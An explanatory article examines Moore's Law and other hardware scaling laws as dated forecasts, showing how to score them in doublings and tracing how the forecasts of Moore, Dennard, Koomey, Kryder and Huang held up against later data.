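# Moore's Law as a forecast, and how to test the scaling laws proposed to replace it

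## What a scaling law claims, and what a date adds

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who in 1965 forecast a doubling every year and in 1975 changed the rate to every two years. Intel's own account, *Moore's Law*, says that it is not a law of nature. It began as an observation about a young industry, and Intel and its competitors then adopted it as a target. The number of transistors has kept doubling roughly every two years for more than fifty years, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023).

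Moore's Law's record has encouraged people to propose successors. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, announced a Tau Scaling Law in 2026, and AI researchers speak of neural scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing work used to train it. Broadly, a scaling law is a stated regular relation between a measure of technology and either time or an input such as computing work or money. Some scaling laws contain no dates, even though many people read such laws as timetables. When a law does contain dates, a small error in the rate can make them badly wrong.

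### Chips, transistors and nodes

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a circuit whose transistors and wiring sit on one piece of silicon, called a die. Manufacturers build many dies side by side on a silicon wafer, cut them apart, and seal them in packages that connect them to the rest of the machine.

"Transistors per chip" is ambiguous when a package holds more than one die, as in some of today's largest processors. NVIDIA gives 336 billion transistors for its Rubin GPU of 2026, a processor for AI work that joins two dies in a single package. Counting by the die instead of the package gives about half that number. The difference is one doubling, or two years of progress at the pace of Moore's Law.

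Transistor density avoids this problem by dividing the count by the area, usually in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). But some circuits pack more tightly than others, so a density figure is of little use unless the reader knows which circuit it describes. Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) reported 286 MTr/mm² for a block of memory cells from the 5 nm process of TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker. Logic circuits, which do the calculating, are less regular and less dense. Mark Bohr of Intel proposed in 2017 taking a weighted average over two common logic cells and reporting memory separately, while the processor designer Arm gave up on a single figure.

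A process node is the name of a chip-manufacturing generation, such as "3 nm". The number used to be the length of the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current. Each generation made features about 30% smaller in both directions, reducing their area to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it had been, so each new node roughly doubled transistor density. In the mid-1990s the names stopped matching the gate lengths. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, according to Samuel K. Moore, and IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* gives 15 nm for the gates of "7-nanometer" transistors.

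A node's name also doesn't determine its transistor density. Tom's Hardware, in *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*, reported estimates from the analysis firm TechInsights for three nodes at or near the 2 nm class: 313 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's, 238 million for Intel's and 231 million for Samsung's. A forecast that a company will reach "2 nm" by some year is therefore about the name of a process and doesn't specify its density.

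### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every d years, its level after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings in time t. With d in years, yearly growth is 2^(1/d) − 1. A doubling time of one year means growth of 100% a year, and a doubling time of two years means growth of about 41% a year, since the square root of 2 is about 1.414. A yearly growth rate g corresponds to a doubling time of d = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

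Some authors write the same curve with the constant e. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses p₀ × e^(μt) for the cost of a technology, where μ is negative if the cost is falling. For a quantity that doubles every d years, μ is ln 2 / d, or about 0.35 when d is two. A continuous rate of 35% and yearly growth of 41% therefore describe the same curve, though a careless reader can take them for different forecasts.

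Two measurements are enough to work out an average doubling time. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. The count grew by a factor of about 25 million, whose base-2 logarithm is 24.6, so it doubled 24.6 times in 50 years, or once every 2.03 years. Checking whether the growth was steady in between requires the whole series and the right kind of chart.

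The right kind has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 1 billion to 2 billion. Taking logarithms of the growth formula shows what happens to the curve:

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/d

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d, so steady exponential growth looks straight on such a chart, and a change in the doubling time makes a bend. But large misses look small. On a chart 20 centimetres tall that just fits the rise from 1971 to 2021, a factor of two takes up 8 millimetres.

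Small differences in the doubling time have large effects if one waits long enough:

| Doubling time | Yearly growth | Factor after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 32 | 1,024 | about 1,050,000 |
| 18 months | 59% | 10 | 102 | about 10,300 |
| 24 months | 41% | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 36 months | 26% | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |

People often quote both 18 and 24 months as the doubling time in Moore's Law. Farmer and Lafond apply 24 months to the number of transistors and 18 months to the speed of computation. Over five years, the growth implied by the two doubling times differs by a factor of less than two, which noisy measurements could easily hide. Over twenty years, doubling every 24 months gives growth of about a thousandfold, while doubling every 18 months gives about ten thousandfold.

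### Time trends and input relations

Moore's Law is a time trend, meaning that its chart has the date on the horizontal axis. An input relation instead has an input on that axis, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model) or cumulative production (the total number of units ever made).

The classic input relation goes back to Wright's 1936 study of airplanes. For many products, the cost of a unit falls by a constant factor every time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested forecasts from this relation on 51 products and technologies. They write it as y = y₀ + ωx, where y is the logarithm of the cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is the slope, which is negative when costs fall. The relation doesn't include the year, so it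 can't yield a date by itself.

In a hypothetical example, a firm makes a sensor that costs $100 at the start of 2026, and its records show that the cost falls by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production. By this relation, the cost will reach $50 after 3.1 doublings, because 0.8 to the power of 3.1 is about 0.5. The relation doesn't give a year, so the firm also has to forecast its own production. If it expects cumulative production to double every two years, the sensor will cost $50 after 6.2 years, in early 2032.

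Now suppose that the firm is somewhat wrong about the slope, or about its sales, or about both:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Production doubles every 2 years | Production doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 years (2032) | 9.3 years (2035) |
| 15% | 8.5 years (2034) | 12.8 years (2038) |

The wait is the number of doublings needed times the length of each one, so the errors multiply. In the worst case here, the firm needs 37% more doublings and each takes 50% longer, so the wait is slightly more than twice the forecast. The errors could also have gone in opposite directions and partly cancelled, but the firm can't count on that.

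The same point limits how far one can rely on published tests of input relations. Lafond and colleagues ran backtests, which compare forecasts made only from past data with what followed. For production, however, they assumed that the forecaster already knew the future figures, which they describe as common practice. Their results therefore measure how well one can forecast cost given production, not how well anyone could have predicted the year in which a given cost would be reached.

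The two kinds of law can be impossible to tell apart when production grows at a steady exponential rate r, because costs then fall at the steady rate μ = ωr and the data fit a time trend as well as an input relation. In the sensor example, production that doubles every two years makes the cost fall by 10.6% a year, and a chart of cost against time would be exactly as straight as a chart of cost against production. Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production follows a fairly smooth exponential in most of their data, and that the two kinds of forecast did about equally well.

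The two forecasts diverge when the input's growth rate changes. If the sensor firm halves its output, the time trend still predicts a price of $50 in 2032, while the input relation predicts that price in a later year. Lafond and colleagues therefore find the time trend more convenient for business-as-usual forecasts. They prefer the input relation for policy because a government can use it to estimate the effect of paying for more production, but this works only if production actually lowers the cost.

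### Dated targets and how to score them

A dated target is a claim that a named quantity will reach a named level by a named date. An early example is Gordon Moore's prediction in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that by 1975 the number of components per circuit "for minimum cost" would be 65,000. The cost condition excludes a showpiece that a laboratory could build once at enormous expense.

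Targets today are often harder to check. TSMC has announced a process called A14, with over 20% more logic density than its N2 process and production on track for 2028. To check this, we would need to know N2's density and how density is counted. We would also need to decide what "production" means, since a first batch of wafers and full commercial volume can be many months apart. The promised gain is only about a quarter of a doubling, so a change in how density is counted could have a larger effect than the gain itself.

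A target used for planning should also have an error range, an interval expected to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Farmer and Lafond argue that single-number forecasts have limited value unless they are very accurate, and can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously.

Once the date has passed, a convenient score is the error in doublings:

error = log₂(actual value / forecast value)

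An error of zero means the forecast was exact, +1 means the actual value was twice the forecast, and −1 means it was half. As percentages, these last two misses look unequal (100% over and 50% under), although for an exponential trend they are the same size. Multiplying the error by the doubling time gives roughly how early or late the technology is. For example, a quantity that should double every two years and has an error of −1 is about two years behind.

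The transistor counts above can be used to practice scoring a forecast, though nobody issued this one. Starting from 2,308 transistors in 1971, doubling every two years gives 77 billion in 2021. The actual average was 58.2 billion, so the error is −0.4 doublings, or just under ten months of growth at that rate.

When the only mistake is in the doubling time, the error after t years, in doublings, is t × (1/d_actual − 1/d_forecast). If the forecast doubling time is 18 months and the actual one is 24, the forecast becomes too high by another one-sixth of a doubling each year. It is one doubling too high after six years and 3.3 doublings too high after twenty, which is the tenfold gap in the table of growth rates.

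People use such dates anyway, because chips and the plans around them take years. Designers make an AI chip for a particular process node, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, so a late node can disrupt a product schedule. A firm building a factory has to guess what its customers will want when it opens. In AI policy, *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses the slowing of Moore's Law to argue that industry trends now favour specialised AI chips over general-purpose ones. Research budgets have also followed the forecast. Chip makers organised their research roadmaps around Moore's Law, according to IEEE's *Moore's Law*, and the Computer History Museum's page *1965* calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy.

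## How well Moore's doubling forecasts held

Moore's 1965 forecast was about one doubling too high after ten years. The rate he chose in 1975 has held up well, but the change to that rate came about five years earlier than he expected. The 18-month doubling time, which other people introduced, overestimates transistor counts several hundredfold after fifty years.

### The 1965 forecast

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, to forecast the industry's next ten years. Integrated circuits then cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and the military was the main buyer. Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that he wanted to tell readers that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics.

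Moore based his forecast on how the cost per component changes with the number of components on a chip. Adding components (transistors, resistors and diodes) spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each one costs less. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and beyond a certain size the cost of discarded chips outweighs the saving. Moore put the number of components that minimized the cost of each at 50 in 1965, and forecast that it would be about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

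He had five data points. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* names the Fairchild products behind them, using research by David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, and adds two later chips:

| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Yearly doubling from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | half-shift register (probable) | 18 | 16 |
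| 1964 | flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | gate array | 264 (estimate) | 256 |

The chips of 1966 and 1967 came after the article and fit the line almost exactly. They are weak evidence, though, because Moore's colleague Harry Sello picked them in 1967 to illustrate the trend for a talk.

Moore forecast 65,000 components for 1975. Microprocessor Report (2004) complained that his numbers were inconsistent, since ten doublings of 50 components give only 51,200. He probably read the figure off his graph, where the line starts from a single transistor in 1959. Doubling every year from that point gives 65,536 in 1975.

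Small differences in the starting data can greatly change such an extrapolation. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), pointed out that Moore conflated two arguments. Moore's cost curves showed that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965, while the actual chips on his graph went from 7 components to 58 in those years. If we continue each trend to 1975, the cost curves give about 11,000 components and the chips give about 67,000, roughly six times as many.

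*Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that Moore later said there had been nine doublings in the ten years instead of ten. Chips were therefore about a year behind the forecast.

This score depends heavily on one unusual chip. Moore's last data point for 1975 was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a 16,384-bit memory that stores bits as packets of charge and passes them along a row. Tuomi found that Moore drew the point at about 32,000 components but calculated as if the chip had 64,000. The error is −2 if we count one component per bit, −1 if we use the 32,000 on the graph, and almost zero if we use the 64,000 in the calculation. Intel stopped making the chip after a few months.

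Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips available. The finding of nine doublings therefore applies to the most complex chips and doesn't show whether the chip with the lowest cost per component had reached 32,000 components.

### The 1975 forecast

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth in components per chip since 1959 to three sources. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20 times, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling implied about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to "device and circuit cleverness", such as removing the empty space between components.

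Moore thought that cleverer design could add little more density. The components in a CCD were already about as close together as they could be, and he expected at most another factor of four from better packing. From then on, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years "by the end of the decade".

A 640-fold increase over sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. Moore later explained that he had rounded the contribution of cleverness up to half of the total for simplicity, so losing it lengthened the doubling time from one year to two. Tuomi objected that Moore's own line widths give a factor of 25, not 32. The objection is fair, but using 25 still gives a doubling time of 21 months.

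Moore's forecast was weakest on timing. Intel was developing larger CCD memories, and he expected them to sustain yearly doubling for about five more years. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. The CCD memories failed because alpha particles from the packaging material could wipe out several bits at once, and the industry moved to the slower rate right away.

Doubling every year from 1975 to 1980 would have produced 5 doublings, but the two-year rate produced 2.5. A forecast that switched from the yearly rate to the two-year rate in 1980 was therefore 2.5 doublings too high by that year, or nearly a factor of six. If the two-year rate held afterwards, the gap would stay the same, and chips would reach each forecast level about five years late. The usual summary of the 1975 forecast, a doubling every two years, leaves out this delay.

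Another extrapolation in the same paper was less accurate. Moore observed that silicon wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips on them and expected this to continue. A colleague calculated that the trend would lead to 57-inch wafers in 2000. The industry was using 300 mm wafers, about 12 inches across, when Moore recounted this in 2006.

### The 18-month version

The Los Angeles Times attributed the 18-month figure to a rough calculation by David House, an Intel executive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates the figure to around 1975 and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. According to Microprocessor Report, people simply took the midpoint between 12 and 24 months. Moore disowned the figure in a September 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*.

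People also applied the figure to different quantities. Tuomi traced it from transistors per chip in the 1980s to the power of microprocessors around 1990, and then to computing power at a fixed cost. It fits some of these better than others. Our World in Data reports that the computing capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009.

It fails badly for transistor counts. The table below adds the other two rates to the earlier test, which starts from the roughly 2,300 transistors of Intel's 4004 microprocessor of 1971 and compares the forecasts with the 2021 average of 58.2 billion. The table also shows Microprocessor Report's forecasts for 2004, which start from 50 components in 1965, and their errors against the Pentium 4, an ordinary desktop processor with 125 million transistors.

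| Doubling time | Forecast for 2021, from 1971 | Error in doublings | Forecast for 2004, from 1965 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 77 billion | −0.4 | 37 million | +1.8 |
| 18 months | 25 trillion | −8.7 | 3.3 billion | −4.7 |
| 12 months | 2.6 million trillion | −25.4 | 27.4 trillion | −17.7 |

Projected from 1971, doubling every 18 months overshoots the 2021 transistor count by a factor of about 430. Doubling every two years fits that period extremely well, but its projections are too low when they start in 1965, because counts doubled almost every year for the first decade. The fit from 1971 is also partly hindsight. Moore still expected yearly doubling in 1971, so the full fifty years are not a successful forecast.

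### Which chip to count

Manufacturers sell chips of very different sizes at any time, and the choice of chip can change the score more than the choice of law. The largest chip in Microprocessor Report's comparison was an Itanium 2, a server processor with 592 million transistors and a price of $4,226. Against that chip, the two-year forecast from 1965 has an error of +4.0 instead of +1.8.

The spread among chips was already wide in the 1970s. In 1979 Moore published a chart of Intel's recent chips under a line marked as the limit of Moore's Law. Tuomi noted that most of them fell one to three orders of magnitude below the line, or between 3 and 10 doublings. Apple's M1 laptop processor of 2020 had 16 billion transistors, about two doublings below a line that starts at the 4004 and doubles every two years. Cerebras's WSE-2 of 2021, a single chip that took up almost a whole wafer, had 2.6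 trillion and was five doublings above that line.

Many charts of Moore's Law plot the largest chips. The Computer History Museum, for example, reports that the largest microprocessors doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010. Using the largest chips raises the whole line but doesn't change its slope as long as the largest chip remains the same multiple of a typical one. The slope becomes too steep when that multiple grows, for instance because some customers start buying much bigger chips.

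The final transistor count also affects the measured doubling time more over a short period than a long one. Dividing the 2021 count by four, which removes two doublings, lengthens the average doubling time since 1971 only from 2.0 to 2.2 years, but the same change over a single decade would lengthen a doubling time of two years to 3.3. Claims that Moore's Law has sped up or slowed down in the past few years therefore require a more careful choice of chips than claims about fifty years.

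### Two challenges to the record

Tuomi concluded that Moore's Law "never was valid". He argued that it became popular because people could reinterpret it and select the data that supported it. He cited the confusion over the 1975 chip and Moore's 1979 admission that the industry had failed to reach the predicted complexity between 1965 and 1968. Mollick (2006) likewise found that the law's actual performance did not justify the glowing praise it received.

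Moore never claimed much precision. He told Scientific American that precision "wasn't even important for the argument" he was making in 1965, which was that complex chips would be the cheapest source of components. Tuomi's criticism is strong against the 12- and 18-month versions of the law and the habit of switching between them. It is much weaker against the two-year rate for transistor counts, which was within half a doubling after fifty years, the last nineteen of which came after Tuomi wrote. But he was right that people had dropped the cost condition from the law, and a good fit to transistor counts doesn't restore it.

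Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, questioned whether the growth was steady. They collected data on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 and took the densest chip of each year. Transistor counts roughly matched Moore's forecasts, doubling every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Density grew more slowly, doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that.

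The difference comes from the size of the chips, whose area doubled every 8.3 years. Growth rates add, so density doubling every 33 months and area doubling every 100 months give a count that doubles about every 25 months:

1/33 + 1/100 ≈ 1/25

About a quarter of the later growth in transistor counts therefore came from bigger chips. A density forecast based on the two-year rate would be 1.4 doublings too high after ten years, even if transistor counts doubled exactly every two years.

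Burg and Ausubel also found that density rose in waves. In their account, each of six waves raised it at least tenfold in about six years, and at least three years of almost no growth followed. They compared this pattern with steady growth using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises as parameters are added, so lower is better. Steady growth at two successive rates scored −26, a two-wave curve −40 and a six-wave curve −46.

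The waves may reflect Intel's product calendar more than the technology, because a single company's densest chip improves in jumps when a new process arrives. Burg and Ausubel also fitted the six-wave curve after the events, with 18 adjustable parameters for about half a century of yearly data. They didn't test whether someone in the middle of a flat period could have predicted the next wave. Their result still gives a reason to distrust short records, because a forecaster relying on one would have predicted far too much growth if it covered a wave and almost none if it fell between waves.

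### The slowdown after 2010

*Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) reports that AMD and Intel were still on track with two-year doubling in 2010, when both sold processors with more than a billion transistors. Intel had planned a new manufacturing process every two years, from 130 nm in 2001 to 32 nm in 2009, according to Microprocessor Report. The 22 nm process arrived on that schedule in 2011. At the same pace, 14 nm would have followed in 2013 and 10 nm in 2015, but Intel shipped its first 14 nm processors in 2014 and didn't ship 10 nm processors in volume until 2019.

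Intel argued in its defence that each step had become bigger. By the weighted measure that Mark Bohr proposed in 2017, its density rose from 15.3 million transistors per mm² at 22 nm to 37.5 million at 14 nm and 100.8 million at 10 nm, or 2.7 doublings in two steps. If 10 nm had arrived in 2017, density would have doubled every 2.2 years on average, and the larger steps would have nearly made up for the longer waits. But 10 nm took until 2019, so the average doubling time was 2.9 years.

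Progress since then has been even slower. TechInsights estimates a density of 238 MTr/mm² for Intel's 18A process, which entered production in 2025. That is only 1.2 doublings above the 10 nm figure from six years earlier. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but the difference in methods would have to have a very large effect for the two-year rate to have held. From 2011 to 2025, Intel's density doubled about 4 times. It would have doubled 7 times at the two-year rate, and 5 times even at the 33-month rate that Burg and Ausubel found.

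Intel's troubles were partly specific to Intel, so TSMC is a useful comparison. TSMC's N2 process entered production in late 2025, and the company promises over 20% more logic density from A14 in 2028. If the gain is close to 20%, density at that rate would double about every eleven years. One step is a short record, for the reasons above, but it covers the leading manufacturer's present and near future.

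Memory cells have shrunk less than logic. Moore showed a six-transistor memory cell from 2002 that took up a fraction of the area of a single electrical contact from 1978. But TSMC's densest memory cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5 nm process of 2020 and N3E, the 3 nm version that entered production in 2023. N2 brought a modest improvement. This kind of memory takes up much of a processor's area, so a whole chip gains less from a new process than the logic figure suggests.

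Moore also forecast in 1965 that the cost of a component would fall to a tenth by 1970, which means halving every 18 months. Prices kept close to that pace for decades. According to Moore's *Keynote Transcript* (1997), the average price of a transistor had fallen by almost six orders of magnitude in about thirty years, or nearly tenfold every five years. This average covers everything the industry sold, including cheap memory, so it doesn't measure the cost of manufacturing a component on an advanced processor.

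CSET's *AI Chips* estimates what a contract manufacturer would charge for chips with the same number of transistors made on different processes. The price falls from $2,433 on the 90 nm process of 2004 to $453 on the 28 nm process of 2011, halving about every three years. The next halving takes seven years, to $233 on the 7 nm process of 2018. The price is then $238 on the 5 nm process of 2020, because each 5 nm wafer cost about 80% more than a 7 nm wafer, which cancelled the gain in density. These are modelled prices for a single year, and prices usually fall as a process gets older. Even so, they don't support the idea that each new generation still makes transistors much cheaper.

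### Has Moore's Law ended?

Moore expected his law to end, and in 2005 he thought the industry would reach a fundamental limit in another 10 to 20 years, according to *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, declared the law dead in 2022 while defending the prices of new graphics cards. EEJournal makes the narrower claim that the law has ended for flat chips made in one piece.

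Intel has argued the opposite. In a paper for the transistor's 75th anniversary, Ann Kelleher, its head of technology development, was confident that the company would maintain Moore's Law "for the next decade or longer" (Intel, *Press Kit*). She was counting on advances in packaging and architecture as well as in the manufacturing process. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said he had bet the whole company on the 18A manufacturing process (Colvin, 2024, *The creator of Moore's law said it couldn't 'continue forever'*). But in 2023 he had conceded that the doubling time was by then closer to three years.

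Much of the disagreement is about what to count. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one die, and its Rubin GPU of 2026 has 336 billion on two. The count per package doubled 2.1 times in four years, slightly faster than Moore's Law, but the count per die doubled only 1.1 times. The H100's die was already close to the largest that a lithography machine can expose in one piece, so NVIDIA could not make the die much bigger and joined two together instead.

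This is a real engineering achievement, and it benefits customers who need one very powerful processor. But it isn't what Moore forecast in 1965, because a second die adds cost as well as transistors. On the evidence here, the two-year doubling still holds for the largest packages but has ended for density. The claim about cost has the weakest support, and outsiders can't easily check it because manufacturers don't publish their cost per transistor. Burg and Ausubel also had to stop their series in 2013 because Intel no longer released the technical data they needed.

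## How other dated forecasts about hardware turned out

Most other well-known forecasts about computer hardware were less accurate than the forecast that transistor counts would double every two years. Clock speeds stalled around 2005, although Intel had expected 30 GHz by 2010. Energy efficiency kept improving, but much more slowly than before. Hard drives in 2020 held about a twentieth of the capacity forecast in 2009. Studies of larger collections of forecasts report success rates from 14% to 76%, largely because they used very different rules for judging success.

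### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip run hotter. Their rule, now known as Dennard scaling, is to lower the voltage in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. For a shrink of 30%, the usual step between two process nodes, it works as follows:

1. Every length, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, falls to 0.7 of its old value, and so does the voltage. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays constant.
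2. The gate's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. It falls to 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7.
3. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock, which sets the pace of the chip's operations, can run about 1.4 times as fast.
4. Switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency. It falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 0.49.
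5. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49, so power per unit of area doesn't change.

Each new node therefore offered twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same total power.

The rule ignores the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but below that threshold the current falls exponentially instead of stopping. How steeply it falls depends on temperature and doesn't improve as the transistor shrinks. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can multiply the leakage by up to ten. Designers who lowered the supply voltage also had to lower the threshold to keep transistors fast, so leakage grew rapidly from node to node.

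Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two limits that ended Dennard scaling. Manufacturers had difficulty reducing the voltage below 1 volt, and the insulator under the gate leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Switching to a hafnium-based insulator in 2007 helped with the leakage but not with the voltage.

If the voltage can't fall, the power in step 4 becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, so power density doubles. Even if the clock stays at its old speed, power density rises by about 40%.

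Engineers knew about this limit long before it mattered. Dennard's 1974 paper mentioned leakage, and in a 1995 paper he and his co-authors expected it to remain manageable through 2004, the last year they covered. They didn't predict trouble in 2005, but anyone extrapolating the trend could have read about the mechanism that would stop clock speeds from rising.

Forecasts from the early 2000s still assumed rapid growth in clock speeds. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's joint plan, projected speeds of about 11.5 GHz for 2010. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, said in 2002 that the company was on track for 30 GHz by 2010.

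Clock speeds have instead stayed at roughly 4 to 6 GHz since 2005. If 4 GHz is taken as the result for 2010, the roadmap's forecast was too high by 1.5 doublings and Intel's by 2.9. These errors could usefully be converted into years of delay if the trend had only slowed, but clock speeds have hardly risen since. In 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, because of the heat problem, and chip makers turned to putting several cores on each chip. Transistor counts kept doubling, so a forecast of them was still accurate after one of clock speed had failed.

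### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey and three co-authors reported in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had been about 2.6 years since 2000. The end of Dennard scaling explains much of the slowdown, since falling voltages had been a major source of the efficiency gains.

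Over a decade the two rates give

2^(10/1.57) ≈ 83 and 2^(10/2.6) ≈ 14

so a forecast made in 2000 at the old rate would have been about six times too high in 2010, an error of −2.5 doublings. Koomey's own comparison, 100-fold against 16-fold, uses doubling times rounded to 1.5 and 2.5 years.

If the later analysis is right, Koomey's law had been out of date for ten years when he published it. In the original fit, a straight line explained over 98% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. But fifty years at the old rate is 32 doublings, and a shortfall of two or three at the end barely affects the fit, so a forecaster needs to examine the most recent years separately.

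In 2014 AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, aimed to make its mobile processors 25 times as energy-efficient by 2020. It reported a factor of 31.7, an error of +0.3 doublings, and Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that AMD had exceeded its goal. Unlike most forecasters, AMD could direct its engineers to improve the quantity on which it would be judged. Its success is therefore poor evidence about processors in general, whose efficiency was improving at less than half AMD's rate.

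### Kryder's law

Kryder's law is about hard drives, which store data magnetically on spinning disks. In 2005, Scientific American named it after Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. The number of bits per square inch of disk had grown about 1,100-fold since 1990, doubling every 18 months. But it had doubled only about every 2.2 years between 1956 and 1990, so the law described an unusually fast period.

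*After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) contains the clearest dated forecast. Assuming that density would keep growing by about 40% a year, Kryder and Kim predicted that a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40 in 2020. A news report on the paper, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the capacity as "more than 14 TB". Neither figure follows directly from the growth rate, which would take drives of this kind from about 0.6 TB in 2009 to 24 TB in 2020. The score below uses the 40 TB in the paper's abstract.

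Two-disk 2.5-inch drives held about 2 TB in 2020, so the forecast's error was −4.3 doublings. Against the lower figure of 14 TB, the error is −2.8. Even the largest enterprise drives, which are bigger and contain many more disks, reached only 20 TB that year, according to TechTarget's *Enterprise HDDs hit 20 TB, boost throughput in 2020*.

The price forecast was wrong by nearly the same amount. Forty terabytes for $40 is $1 per terabyte, but Cai found in *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* that the cheapest drives cost about $19 per terabyte from mid-2019. That put storage per dollar 4.2 doublings below the forecast. In December 2020, $40 bought a new drive that held 500 gigabytes (GB), one-eightieth of the forecast capacity.

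A check halfway through would have shown that the forecast was off track. The Register (2014) noted that 2.5-inch drives stored 500 GB per disk, or 667 GB at best, while the forecast was for 20 TB per disk by 2020. Reaching 20 TB from 500 GB would have taken growth of about 85% a year for six years.

DSHR's Blog (2016), written by the storage engineer David Rosenthal, shows that the fall in storage prices began to slow in 2010. Floods in Thailand disrupted drive production in 2011, so the floods did not start the slowdown. By 2014 storage cost more than seven times what the earlier trend implied. Prices had been falling by 30–40% a year. Four more years at 40% would have cut them to 13% of their 2010 level, so a sevenfold gap means that they had hardly fallen at all.

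The two uses of "40%" are easy to confuse. If the cost of a disk stays the same, density growing by 40% a year lowers the cost per byte by 29% a year, while lowering the cost per byte by 40% a year requires density to grow by 67% a year. Over ten years, density grows 29-fold in the first case and 165-fold in the second.

The main cause was a delay in adopting new recording technology. In a 2008 roadmap reproduced on DSHR's Blog (2016), Seagate expected heat-assisted recording to replace the existing method in 2009 and another method, bit-patterned media, to follow in 2013. Heat-assisted recording uses a laser to briefly warm each spot on the disk so that the drive can write smaller bits. It was much harder to manufacture than Seagate had expected, and enterprise customers were still waiting for it in 2020.

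Later forecasts used a lower rate and still proved too optimistic. AIwire (2014) reported an industry roadmap in which density would grow by 30% a year and drives would reach 100 TB by 2025. Seagate now offers drives of 40 to 44 TB, less than half that. Slashdot's *60TB Hard Drives Arriving in 2028, According To Industry Roadmap* reports that engineers at the professional body IEEE have moved the 100 TB date to 2037, a delay of twelve years added within about a decade.

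Kryder and Kim mainly compared hard drives with 13 possible replacements, and they concluded that drives would still be the cheapest per terabyte in 2020. That was correct, even though flash memory improved well beyond the limits the paper expected. A forecast that ranks technologies can still be right when the growth rate it assumes for each is far off, unlike a forecast of capacity by a given date.

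### Huang's law

Jensen Huang observed in 2018 that NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) were 25 times faster than five years earlier, and said that Moore's Law would have made them ten times faster. His tenfold figure matches the version of the law with doubling every 18 months, not Moore's own two-year rate. Journalists turned the observation into Huang's law, which usually states that GPU performance more than doubles every two years. This claim is much weaker than Huang's figure, since doubling every two years gives a factor of 5.7 in five years, while a factor of 25 requires doubling every 13 months.

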